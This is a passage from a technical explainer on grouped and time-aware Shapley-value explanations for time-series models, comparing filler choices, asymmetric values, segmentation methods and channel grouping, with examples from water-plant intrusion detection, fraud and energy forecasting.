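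Attack 21 is the exception. The intruders tampered with a valve and a tank-level sensor in stage 1, but ShaTS gave 26.7% to AIT503, a water-quality sensor in stage 5. This could be an estimation error or a delayed effect of the attack. It could also be that AIT503's readings happened to be unusual during the attack, and the network learned to use them to identify that part of the record. In that case, the result would be useful, because it would show engineers that the network might miss the same attack next time.

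The researchers' data split makes such a shortcut possible. They cut the record into 1,000-second segments and used the first 80% of each for training and validation and the rest for testing, with 50-second gaps between the parts. They trained the final network on the training and validation data. Of the 21 detected attacks, 12 neither started nor ended within the test data, so they must have been under way both before and after the test portion. The network had therefore probably trained on other parts of the same attacks. The results show how well ShaTS explains alarms about attacks that the network had probably trained on, and it might do better or worse on new ones.

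A correct answer can also be misleading. If the network relies mainly on one device but a poor explanation names another, which happens to be the intruders' target, the explanation would still count as a success in the table. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 13 hits, since choosing devices at random would give fewer than one on average. But a high score for finding targets still depends on both the network and the explanation, and a poor score could be due to either.

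A *deletion test* would check the explanation against the network by masking the device with the highest Shapley value, running the network again, and measuring how far the probability falls. For Attack 19, the researchers could have replaced AIT504's readings with background values and checked whether the alarm stopped. Masking FIT504, FIT503 and PIT502 during the two attacks on P501 would show whether the network depended on them. Neither the fraud study nor the water-plant study reports such a test.

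### Days and channels in one energy forecast

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of player into a single game in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. They forecast hourly electricity demand for a German grid operator one week ahead. Their network, SHAPformer, reads the past week of demand together with the month, weekday, hour, holidays, temperature and rainfall. They treated each of the seven days of past demand and each of the other six channels as a single player, so the game has 13 players and 8,192 coalitions.

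Hertel and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training so that the network could forecast from any coalition of inputs without filler values. An exact explanation took 0.60 seconds. The network's typical error was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for an ordinary network of the same kind, so the ability to handle missing inputs raised the error by about 1%.

Past demand was the most important input overall, followed by the weekday and the hour, and rainfall had almost no effect. Splitting past demand into daily players revealed detail that a single player would have hidden. In a forecast starting on 17 December 2019, past demand lowered the predictions for days three to seven. Hertel and colleagues trace this mainly to the last two days of the input, when average demand was lower than at the start of the week.

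When the channels were the players, the holiday channel raised predicted demand on ordinary weekdays in both December forecasts that the researchers examined. Apparently the network had learned to predict low demand in December because of the Christmas period, and to raise its prediction for weeks without holidays. The forecasts can still be sensible, but an engineer who assumed that the network's starting point was a working day would misread the Shapley values.

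Hertel and colleagues also explained the ordinary network, using other SHAP methods. It seemed to rely more on the hour and weekday and much less on past demand. They conclude that two networks can be about equally accurate but use different inputs. This is plausible, since a network can infer the usual daily pattern from either the calendar or last week's demand. But the two explanations also handled missing inputs differently, so some of the difference may come from the explanation method.

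The ranking of past demand also depends on its being split into seven players, one for each day. Suppose the model could recover the daily pattern from any one of the seven past days or from the hour channel. The eight players would be interchangeable and each would get an eighth of the credit, so past demand would get 7/8 and the hour 1/8. If past demand were a single player, it and the hour would each get half. A mixed game can show which day mattered, but it isn't a neutral way to compare divided and undivided channels.

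### When the time view is blank

In some studies, the explanation by feature is informative while the one by time shows almost nothing. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (2025), for example, examines models of people's health over many years. In one experiment, the outcome is positive if a person experiences two kinds of life event, called Dynamic and Loss, and the first Dynamic event comes before the first Loss event. SHAP values combined by feature showed these two kinds of event as the most influential inputs for most of the models, but values combined by time showed no clear trend.

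These were sums of separate values, not grouped Shapley values, but grouping by instant might not have helped much. The rule depends on the order of two events, which can occur at different times in different people's lives, and an average over the whole population mixes those times together. The mostly flat time curves of Zhao and colleagues are a similar case, because a single feature, the past values of the quantity being forecast, dominated on two of their three real datasets.

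The fraud study avoided this problem by counting events backwards from the alarm. Each instant therefore meant the same thing in every history, so the average could show that recent events mattered most. The health data might also show a pattern if the researchers counted time from each person's first Loss event, because any Dynamic events that helped produce a positive outcome would then appear before time zero.

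## What should stand in for a masked instant or channel?

Every Shapley value so far depends on what replaced the masked cells. The replacements can come from a fixed reference window, real samples, or samples consistent with the unmasked cells.

If b is the fixed reference and X′ is a random window from the data, the three value functions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\;b_{\bar S})\\
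\text{sampled:}\quad & v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\;X'_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\;X'_{\bar S})\mid X'_S=x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_S$ stands for the kept cells and $\bar S$ marks the masked ones.

A fixed filler, usually zero or the channel's average, needs only one run of the network per coalition. The Shapley values then explain why the network returns 0.90 for this window but 0.10 for the reference, the same window with every value replaced by the filler. That comparison only makes sense if the reference is a believable alternative. Zero is a channel's average if the data are standardised, but in raw units a tank level of zero means an empty tank.

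Replacing a masked value with its average can also mislead. Suppose a tank is always either nearly empty or nearly full, and the network raises an alarm at any level in between. The average level is in between, so masking the tank sets off the alarm. Averaging also produces invalid one-hot inputs. If a valve is open 70% of the time, its two rows become (0.7, 0.3), which is not a possible valve state, even when both rows are in one player.

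Sampled fillers avoid both problems because every replacement is a real reading. They show which inputs the network itself uses, but they require many runs per coalition. Conditional fillers estimate the output we would expect if we knew only the kept values, so their results depend on the data as well as the network.

Zhao and colleagues compared averages, samples and conditional fillers on nine forecasting models with 24-step windows. For each model, they calculated the average position of a feature's credit within the window. Replacing averages with samples moved that position by at most 1.4 steps. Conditional fillers moved it by about one step or less in eight models and by three steps in the ninth. This is weaker support for using averages than it seems, because most of the credit curves were nearly flat, and the average position of a flat curve stays near the middle of the window whatever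 the filler.

### Jumps in time and mismatches between channels

In the time-instant game, real and background values meet along the time axis. Take a model with one channel that adds up every change from one instant to the next:

$$f=|x_2-x_1|+|x_3-x_2|$$

Suppose the real window is (5, 5, 5) and the background is 0. The last column of the table is for a similar model that counts only rises, max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₃ − x₂).

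| Instants kept | Input | All changes | Rises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5, 5, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 5, 0, 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| all | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first model returns 0 for both the real window and the background, but 10 when only the middle instant keeps its value, because masking the other instants creates two jumps in a level that was constant.

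The Shapley values for this model are still all zero. Swapping real and background values turns each upward jump into a downward jump of the same size, and the model treats the two alike, so a coalition and its complement always give the same output. If T contains every instant outside S except i, then

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=-\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

Shapley's formula gives S and T equal weight, so each contribution cancels against another.

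That cancellation happens only when the model responds equally to rises and falls. With the model that counts only rises, the three instants receive −2.5, 0 and +2.5, although nothing rises in the real window or in the background. The feature-group game never masks only part of the channel, so the channel correctly receives 0.

Real samples don't remove the jumps, because they come from another day. A coalition that keeps five of the water plant's ten seconds has, on average, five places where a kept second is next to a masked one.

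Masking whole channels keeps each series smooth, at least when all of a channel's filler comes from the same background window. The mismatch is then between channels. For example, the network might receive readings that show a pump running but nothing flowing through the pipe. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where combining features from different people can produce a husband who has never married.

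A network trained to detect tampering may classify such a hybrid as an attack, and the explanation would then attribute to a device an alarm that the mask caused. Engineers can check for this by mixing channels, or seconds, from two normal windows and running the network on the result. If the alarm probability is high, masking alone can raise the alarm.

Correlated channels make the problem worse, because masking one channel's whole history leaves its near-copies in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which two channels were almost identical. They measured the pair's joint value, the accuracy the forecast loses when both are masked. The pair received about 104% of that value when the players were single cells and 347%, give or take 124 points, when they were whole channels. With whole channels, the split between the two also varied from one trained network to the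 next. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two games have different coalitions and that masking an entire history takes the input far from the training data, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Fillers that fit the rest of the window

Conditional fillers solve the steady-window problem. If levels rarely change within three instants, keeping a 5 in the middle means filling both sides with values near 5, so the model's output stays near 0 for every coalition.

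To produce such fillers, one has to estimate how the inputs depend on each other. The simplest approach in *shapr*, the package from Jullum and colleagues, treats the data as multivariate Gaussian. The masked cells then have the conditional average

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

where μ holds the averages and Σ the covariances. For example, suppose a standardised tank level has a correlation of 0.9 from one second to the next. If we keep a reading of 2, the fillers for the next second have an average of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19, compared with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 if we knew nothing.

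Fitting a Gaussian to the full water-plant window would require estimating 238,395 separate variances and covariances, and the window's one-hot inputs are far from Gaussian. Other approaches in *shapr* draw replacement values from training samples that resemble the kept cells, or from a neural network trained to fill gaps. Tampering makes all these approaches harder because a falsified reading may not resemble anything in the record, so there is little data on which values should accompany it.

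Another approach uses no fillers and instead fits a regression to predict the network's output directly from the kept cells. The prediction serves as v(S). Fitting a separate regression for each coalition is impractical with 690 cells as players, but practical with groups, since the plant's six stages require 62 regressions and its ten instants require 1,022. A single regression can also cover all the coalitions. To choose between approaches, Jullum and colleagues average the squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the network's actual output. The lowest score identifies the best approach, but it doesn't show how close that approach's estimates are to the true v(S), since even perfect estimates wouldn't score zero.

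### Credit for a channel the model never reads

With conditional fillers, an input can receive credit although the network ignores it, as in the earlier example of three correlated readings. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, work through the smallest case, a model f = βx₂ that has x₁ as an input but doesn't use it. Both inputs average 0, and knowing x₁ makes αx₁ the best guess for x₂. The conditional value function is then

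$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=\beta\alpha x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=\beta x_2$$

and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\beta\alpha x_1\qquad\qquad \phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac12\beta\alpha x_1$$

Suppose x₁ is a flow sensor and x₂ is a tank level, both inputs and β equal 1, and α equals 0.8. The flow sensor receives 0.4 even though the model doesn't use it, and the tank level receives 0.6. With sampled fillers, they would receive 0 and 1.

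In the time-instant game, the same effect makes conditional values a poor guide to which moments the network reads.

Jullum and colleagues accept this consequence in *groupShapley*. In their version of the null-player property, a group gets zero only if it contributes nothing, either directly or through features it correlates with. They object to sampled fillers because these ignore dependence between features and can therefore give inconsistent explanations. In the later *shapr* paper, they add that a network's output for an implausible combination has little practical relevance.

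The opposing argument, which Heskes and colleagues attribute to Janzing and co-authors, is that a network's inputs are distinct from the quantities they measure. For example, overwriting the flow reading in a computer's memory doesn't change the water level. To find out what causes the network's output, we should therefore change some inputs and leave the others alone, as sampled fillers do.

Heskes and colleagues object to both kinds of filler. They consider a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature, and two days at 13 degrees, one in winter and one in autumn. With sampled fillers, both days get the same explanation, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Conditional fillers reflect the season, but they would also credit a variable that only shares a cause with the temperature. Their proposed *causal Shapley values* use only the influence that a kept variable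 has on a masked one. This requires a diagram of which variables cause which. An engineer might be able to draw one for a water plant, but a bank could hardly draw one for its customers.

Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with marital status and family relationship among its inputs. Sampled fillers showed that the network depended more on marital status. Conditional fillers gave the two features equal values because each nearly determines the other. An engineer who wants to know which sensor a network depends on should therefore use sampled fillers.

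An auditor may want the conditional version. If the fraud network had ignored the client's age but used other features that reveal it, age would have had a Shapley value of zero with sampled fillers, and the bias could have gone unnoticed.

The choice of filler also affects how we test an explanation. Zhao and colleagues calculated Shapley values with average fillers, deleted the highest-ranked cells in steps, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. The Shapley ranking beat a ranking based on masking one cell at a time in 26 of 27 runs when deleted cells were replaced with averages, but in 11 with conditional averages. Some of the conditional fillers for one dataset were poor, but without that dataset the Shapley ranking still won only 5 of 18 runs. An explanation that passes a deletion test with one filler may fail it with another, so the filler should be reported with the result.

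### Adding the instants in order

Shapley's formula averages over every order of arrival, including those in which the last second of a window comes first. Frye and colleagues drop that requirement. Their *asymmetric Shapley values* give each order π a chosen weight w(π):

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\bigr]$$

where $P_i$ is the set of players that come before i in that order. The values still add up to the full difference, and null players still get zero. Only symmetry goes, so two equally useful players can receive different amounts. If the whole weight is on the chronological order, the value of instant t is

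$$\phi_t=v(\{1,\dots,t\})-v(\{1,\dots,t-1\})$$

This is easy to compute. Ten instants require 11 values of v instead of 1,024. The longest history in the fraud study has 2,187 events, so it would require 2,188 values. That is fewer than the 32,000 coalitions that TimeSHAP samples, and the result would be exact.

Suppose all ten seconds of a window are abnormal and any one of them is enough to trigger the alarm. Chronological order gives all the credit to the first second, and reverse order gives it all to the last. If the alarm instead needs all ten, these results swap. More generally, if it needs at least <i>k</i> abnormal seconds, chronological order credits second <i>k</i> and reverse order credits second 11 − <i>k</i>. We can therefore work out <i>k</i> from the two orders together, but not from ordinary Shapley values, which split the credit equally for every <i>k</i>.

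But an instant's credit now depends heavily on a choice the analyst made. The first second isn't more important to the network than the other nine just because chronological order gives it more credit.

Chronological order also doesn't solve the problem of jumps. Each hybrid window has at most one jump between real and background values, but the Shapley values no longer average over many coalitions, so nothing offsets that jump's effect. For the model that adds up all changes, the steady window (5, 5, 5) has chronological Shapley values of 5, 0 and −5, while the ordinary ones were all zero.

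Frye and colleagues tried chronological order on recordings of brain activity. Each recording lasts one second and has 178 steps, and a recurrent network decides whether the person is having a seizure. The ordinary Shapley values, averaged over the data, varied by less than a factor of ten across the whole recording. The chronological values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. The researchers also trained a separate network on each opening stretch of the recording. The accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the chronological values, so the first 25 steps are nearly enough to recognise a seizure.

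The opening steps probably aren't special, though. Each recording is an arbitrary cut from a continuous signal, so reverse order would presumably have favoured the closing steps just as much. The comparison with ordinary values also changes both the type of value and the filler. The researchers used sampled fillers for the ordinary values, but the paper's stated default for everything else is conditional fillers.

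Asymmetric values are less suited to feature groups, because channels have no natural order. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a network returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and its average output is 1/2. When it returns 1, each input has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst assumes that the first input comes before the second, the values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second. Instants have a known order, but an engineer would have to justify an order for devices, perhaps by following the water from one stage to the next. The *shapr* package accepts an order for groups as well as for single features.

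### Amazon's version

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built asymmetric Shapley values into SageMaker Clarify, a tool for explaining models that run on its cloud. According to AWS's *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, Clarify replaces parts of a forecasting model's input with baseline values and records how the forecast changes. In *chronological* mode, it restores the real input from the first time step onwards. In *anti-chronological* mode, it works from the last time step backwards, which AWS suggests for cases such as stock prices, where recent data may dominate. AWS's *sagemaker.core.clarify* also lists a bidirectional mode.

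The user can choose between two levels of detail. *Timewise* explanations give each time step one value for each step of the forecast, so they correspond to the time-instant game. They need less computation and are the default. *Fine-grained* explanations also break the credit down by input variable, but only in chronological order. Neither treats a whole channel as one player. An analyst could add up a channel's fine-grained values, but the sum would not be a grouped value.

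Clarify fills masked values with fixed baselines, although Frye and colleagues, whose paper AWS cites as its source, argued for conditional ones. Its explanations can therefore contain the artificial jumps described above.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS recommends the SHAP library as a replacement for Clarify's explanations but names no substitute for the time-series mode. With a fixed baseline, however, the chronological timewise calculation needs only a loop that restores one more instant before each model run.

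### Paying each channel in instalments

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, bring time into the feature-group game by borrowing from research on long-term agreements, such as countries agreeing to share the cost of cutting pollution. A member might leave early if its remaining payments no longer match its remaining contribution. A payment plan is *time-consistent* if, at every point, what a member has already received plus the Shapley value of what remains equals the amount agreed at the start.

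In the version for neural networks, the members are channels:

1. Compute each channel's Shapley value φ(0, i) by masking its whole history. This is the ordinary feature-group game.
2. Fix the first t instants at their real values for every channel, mask channels only in the rest of the window, and compute the Shapley values φ(t, i) of this smaller game. Repeat for each t.
3. Credit channel i at each step with the drop in its remaining value:

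$$\beta(t,i)=\phi(t,i)-\phi(t+1,i)$$

If a channel is worth 5 for the whole window and 3 once everyone knows the first instant, that instant earns it 2.

This gives every cell a value using T × 2^D coalitions, instead of the 2^(T×D) that cell-by-cell Shapley values need. That is 640 coalitions for the plant's six stages, but still about 176 trillion for its 44 devices.

A channel's entries in the table add up to its grouped Shapley value, because no value is left to assign at the end of the window. An instant's entries add up to its chronological asymmetric value. By efficiency, the values in each smaller game add up to f(X) minus the output with only the first t instants real, so subtracting the totals of two neighbouring games gives the change in output from restoring one more instant.

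The method therefore also gives more credit to the instant that completes a pattern. For the model 2a₃ + 6a₁a₃b₃, it gives 5 to channel a and 3 to channel b, all at instant 3. This correctly shows that channel b matters only at the end, but it hides the model's use of channel a at instant 1.

Villani and colleagues tried the method on household electricity readings, using a small recurrent network that reads ten time steps. They filled masked cells with zeros and drew 1,000 samples for this method and for a cell-level version of KernelSHAP. The results differed strikingly, with larger values and sharper spikes from the new method.

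The comparison may be between different kinds of quantity. Villani and colleagues interpret the value at the oldest step as a feature's overall importance and the value at the newest as the network's sensitivity to the last step. That interpretation fits the remaining totals φ(t, i), not the instalments β(t, i). A total for a whole channel would naturally be larger than the value of a single cell. Villani and colleagues leave it to future work to test faithfulness, stability and robustness, and to find out whether the method works better on readings that are correlated over time.

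Later papers have mostly just cited the idea. The 2023 survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* presents it as a way to make KernelSHAP computationally feasible for larger models. Zhao and colleagues list it among related methods but leave it out of their experimental comparison.

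## How should the boundaries of the groups be drawn?

The water plant's window has only ten instants, so each second can be a player. Longer windows need *segments*, runs of consecutive instants that enter a coalition together. Ten segments of 100 instants would cut the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions of Kim and Park's heart recordings to 1,024. Segments also reduce the artificial jumps that masking creates. Keeping a random half of the 1,000 instants produces about 500 places where real values meet background values, while keeping half of the ten segments produces about five.

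Grouping instants into segments hides any differences between the instants within a segment, and the analyst has to decide where each segment begins and ends. Grouping channels raises the same problem, except that channels have no natural order to limit which ones can be grouped together.

### Fixed, sliding and adaptive windows

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni et al., 2023) proposes three ways to divide hospital records. It cuts each channel separately, so a player is one channel over one stretch of time.

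The *stationary* version cuts the series every <i>l</i> instants. One of the researchers' datasets tracks 62 measurements of patients with brain injuries over 120 hours. Windows of 20 hours reduce its 7,440 cells to 372 players. That is still far too many for exact Shapley values, so the researchers estimate them with KernelSHAP.

A fixed cut can split a pattern in two. The *sliding* version avoids this by moving one window along the series:

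1. Place a window of <i>l</i> instants at the start. In each channel, the cells inside it form one player and the cells outside it form another.
2. Compute the Shapley values of this game and keep those of the inside players.
3. Move the window by a set number of instants and repeat until it reaches the end.
4. Divide each window's value by <i>l</i>, and give each instant the average over all the windows that contain it.

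Each position of the sliding window is a separate game, so the final values need not add up to the output, though they can still rank instants. Suppose a sensor is abnormal in all ten seconds, and any one abnormal second is enough for the model to output an alarm value of 1. A two-second window and the remaining eight seconds can each trigger the alarm alone, so the window gets 1/2 and each of its seconds gets 1/4. The ten seconds then total 2.5 instead of 1.

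The *dynamic* version lets the Shapley values decide where to cut:

1. Treat each channel's whole history as one window and compute the Shapley values.
2. Split in half every window whose value is above a threshold δ.
3. Recompute all the values, and repeat until no window exceeds δ or the number of windows reaches a set maximum.

For one intensive-care patient, this procedure split the heart-rate series once. The earlier half pushed the prediction towards survival, and the later half, when the heart beat faster, pushed it towards death. KernelSHAP had assigned a scattered mix of positive and negative values to individual hours.

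As published, the splitting rule compares δ with a window's signed value rather than its absolute value, so a window that strongly lowers the output stays whole, as does one whose effects cancel. Nayebi and colleagues count cancellation as an advantage because neighbouring instants often get opposite values of about the same size, and they take the near-zero total as a sign that the window is truly unimportant. That is right if the opposite values are noise, but a model that responds to a fall, like 3a₁ − 3a₂, produces the same pattern, and the dynamic version would never split the window.

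The researchers tested all three versions on three clinical datasets, with 50 patient records from each. They altered the cells that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's loss rose. The windows did as well as KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP or better in nearly every test, and on an hour of bedside monitoring data they more than doubled the rise. The main exception was a mortality model, where KernelSHAP came slightly ahead on one of two measures. The comparison somewhat favours the windows, because a grid search had set their lengths and thresholds, while KernelSHAP had no such settings. The reduction in computation is clearer. On the brain-injury data, KernelSHAP needed about 90 gigabytes of memory and 104 seconds, and merging every ten hours into one window cut the processor time by 80%.

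Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, compared the three versions on artificial series for which the correct explanation is known. Each series is flat except for two bursts of waves, and a hand-written model counts the cycles in each burst. They measured how similar each explanation was to the true pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. They also explained a trained classifier's predictions on five real datasets, then checked whether masking the strongest evidence for a prediction lowered its probability and masking the strongest evidence against it raised it.

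| Version | Artificial data, classification | Artificial data, regression | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.153 |
| Sliding | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0.194 |
| Dynamic | 0.534 | 0.867 | 0.176 |
| Random values | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The sliding version did best on average, but it locates the edges of relevant regions imprecisely. In the artificial classification task, it marked 97.5% of the relevant steps, but only 54.2% of the steps it marked were relevant. On real data, results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset, random values scored 0.154 and the sliding version only 0.068, so a good score on a single dataset is weak evidence that a method works well.

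### Do the cuts need to follow the data?

It seems natural to cut where the series changes. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested that idea with eight ways of cutting:

| Method | Where it cuts |
|---|---|
| Equal length | at regular intervals |
| ClaSP | where a small classifier can best tell the two sides apart |
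| Information gain | where a cut reduces entropy most |
| Greedy Gaussian | where separate Gaussian distributions fit the pieces best |
| NNSegment | where neighbouring stretches resemble different parts of the series |
| Binary segmentation | at the biggest change, then again within each half |
| Bottom-up | wherever boundaries remain after merging many short, similar pieces |
| Kernel change-point detection | where the average shifts after a kernel transformation |

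The five datasets cover two gestures with an imaginary gun (GunPoint, 150 instants), hand gestures (UWAVE, 315), eye movements (EOG, 1,250), the brightness of stars (KeplerLightCurves, 4,767) and a shoulder exercise (MilitaryPress, 161). The researchers explained a neural network called ResNet, a random forest, and two classifiers designed for time series, MiniRocket and QUANT, on each dataset. They filled masked segments with zeros or with the average training series.

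They scored the explanations with two measures, both based on replacing instants in order of importance. *AUC Difference* ranks instants by the size of their value, ignoring the sign. Replacements come from an "opposite" series, the class average for which the model gives the predicted class the lowest probability. A *deletion test* starts with the real series and replaces the most important instants first, 4% at a time. A good ranking makes the probability drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An *insertion test* starts with the opposite series and restores the real values in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. AUC Difference is the insertion area minus the deletion area. If a prediction depended on a single instant and the explanation ranked it first, the result would be close to 1.

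*InterpretTime* uses only instants with positive values and replaces them with random noise or with averages. At each step it records the relative drop in the probability S of the predicted class,

$$\bar S=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

where X̄ is the altered series. One score, AUCSE, summarises the drop as more and more of the top-ranked instants disappear. The other, an F-score, also checks that replacing the bottom-ranked instants does little harm.

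For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the scores hardly changed with the segmentation method, the filler or the type of replacement. Equal-length segments did at least as well as the alternatives and required no computation. One reason is that the other methods often produced nearly equal segments. On the star data, however, several methods made some segments very long and others very short.

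Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. This is plausible, since the number limits how precisely an explanation can locate anything, but they published no comparison of different numbers of segments. In a small test on electricity-transformer data with 128 instants, Kim and Park varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16. Their deletion score was highest at 10 and varied by only about 9%, so the minimum length may not need fine tuning within that range.

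### Why a segment's value must be divided by its length

Deletion and insertion tests rank single instants, but a segment has only one value. Copying that value to every instant in the segment makes long segments look too important. Suppose a window of 12 instants has two segments:

| Segment | Length | Shapley value | Copied to each instant | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
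| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The copied values add up to 5.6, seven times the correct total of 0.80, and A's instants all rank above B's. A deletion test that masks the two highest-ranked instants would therefore mask two of A's. If the model is additive and each group's effect is spread evenly over its instants, this lowers the output by 0.10, whereas masking B would lower it by 0.30. Dividing each group's value by the group's length restores the correct total and ranks B's instants first.

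Papadeas and colleagues present this division as new, but Nayebi and colleagues had already used the same formula. In the tests by Papadeas and colleagues, the division improved scores in most cases, and it helped most with methods that produce segments of unequal length. Scores barely changed for equal segments, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

Dividing a segment's Shapley value by its number of instants assumes that every instant contributes equally, which can't be confirmed from the Shapley value alone. All of A's 0.50 might come from a single instant. The undivided value is the right measure of how much a whole segment contributed, and by that measure A ranks first.

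### Where the measures disagree

The choice of segmentation method mattered most for ResNet on the star data. Information gain, greedy Gaussian and binary segmentation all divided those series very unevenly. With a zero filler, their F-scores were lower than the other methods' when the test replaced instants with Gaussian noise, but higher when it replaced them with the overall average. Nearly all the methods had similar AUC Difference scores. Studies that each used only one of these tests could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which methods were best.

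For MiniRocket, the results depended on the filler. On GunPoint, the average series scored best under AUC Difference with every way of cutting the series, while zeros scored best under InterpretTime. In one case with the average filler, Papadeas and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as the test corrupted the series, then rose again. The probability of the original class hardly changed, so the score stayed close to zero. On MilitaryPress, the average again always scored best under AUC Difference, but the best filler under InterpretTime depended on the replacement values.

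The researchers suspect that this happened because they skipped a step. InterpretTime was designed for models that have seen noise during training, but they left the noise out because it made the classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. That makes AUC Difference more believable here, though it has its own bias because its opposite series is also an average. Le Nguyen and Ifrim give a separate reason to distrust zeros. They trained a classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets and then gave it a series of zeros. In 42 cases it was more than 95% confident of the class, so zeros were far from neutral.

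### Segments from learned shapes

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that cutting a series into equal segments breaks up meaningful patterns, such as the spike of a heartbeat. Their method, ShapeX, learns a small set of typical shapes from the training data. The training rewards shapes that help to predict the class, match real stretches of the series, and differ from one another. ShapeX then slides each shape along a new series and groups the instants that match it strongly enough into a segment. It masks a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids sudden jumps.

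On heart recordings in which the important spikes were already labelled, ShapeX located them with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the best rival method. Replacing the straight line with zeros lowered this score only to 0.71, but removing the training term that matches shapes to the data lowered it to 0.24. On 112 public datasets without such labels, Huang and colleagues masked the *least* important instants first and measured how well the classifier still performed. ShapeX had the highest average score.

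These results don't contradict those of Papadeas and colleagues, who tested no learned shapes. Seven of their eight methods detect changes in the signal, which may not matter to the class, whereas ShapeX looks for shapes that do. On the 112 datasets, Huang and colleagues compared ShapeX with other explanation methods. They compared learned segments with equal ones on only two datasets, where the equal ones did clearly worse.

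ShapeX learns its shapes from the class labels, so they may mark informative parts of the series that the explained model doesn't use. It also works only on single-channel series, needs separate training, and has several settings to tune. Equal segments are the sensible starting point for most windows. Learned shapes are worth trying when a short, recognisable pattern recurs at different times.

With several channels, the best way to cut the series can also depend on how the channels are grouped. Kim and Park compared cuts at detected changes with the same number of evenly spaced cuts. Cuts at detected changes scored better when related channels were grouped (25.9 against 23.3) but worse when each channel was separate (18.2 against 20.8), perhaps because changes are harder to detect reliably in one noisy channel.

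Some patterns don't fit within any one segment. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trend, which belongs to the whole series. The method splits the series into components that add up to the original, such as a trend and faster fluctuations, and treats each component as a player.

### Which channels belong together?

The simplest rule is to group features by equipment, as Franco de la Peña and colleagues do at the water plant. Device groups suit a technician who will inspect or replace one part, while process groups suit an operator who needs to know which stage to shut down. Both kinds of group stay the same from one model to the next, so explanations remain comparable, but defining them requires knowledge of the plant.

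Kim and Park instead derive groups from the data, using a measure of dependence called the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). For a pair of channels, it works as follows:

1. Take n readings of both channels from the training data.
2. For each channel, fill an n × n grid K with the similarity between every two of its readings.
3. Compare the two grids:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(HK_1HK_2)$$

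Here H subtracts the averages, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. The result is large if pairs of moments with similar readings in one channel also have similar readings in the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, it can detect a U-shaped relationship. A clustering algorithm then puts strongly dependent channels together and chooses the number of groups.

On deletion tests with four datasets, these groups scored higher than random groups, single channels and groups based on ordinary correlation. Many of them also make sense. In the heart data, for instance, neighbouring chest leads were grouped together. But in the stock-market data, the daily opening, lowest and closing prices formed one group while the highest price was in a group by itself, although all four move almost in step. An analyst should check such groups before using them.

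Dependence can also change over time. In an artificial test where it did, Kim and Park recomputed the groups for each segment. Recovery of the true pattern rose only from 0.531 to 0.545, an increase smaller than the reported spread, and the run took 1.7 times as long.

A more basic limitation is that dependence in the data doesn't determine which channels interact in the model. For example, a network may process two sensors with the same readings separately and combine one of them with an unrelated sensor. Grouping dependent channels keeps near-copies from splitting credit and prevents some impossible combinations of values, but it doesn't ensure that the channels the model uses together share a group.

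### All the lags of one variable

By default, *shapr* merges each variable's lags into one group, using the `group_lags` setting. Jullum and colleagues show both settings with daily weather data. A model that predicts temperature from the last two days forecasts 10.65 degrees below the average for the next day. With separate lags, the latest day accounts for −5.98 and the day before for −4.67. Grouping them would be uninformative, since the only group would receive the whole −10.65. Grouping becomes informative when wind speed is added as a second variable. In one forecast, past temperature contributes −8.90 and wind −1.05 to the first day's prediction, and wind's contribution doubles to −2.11 for the second day.

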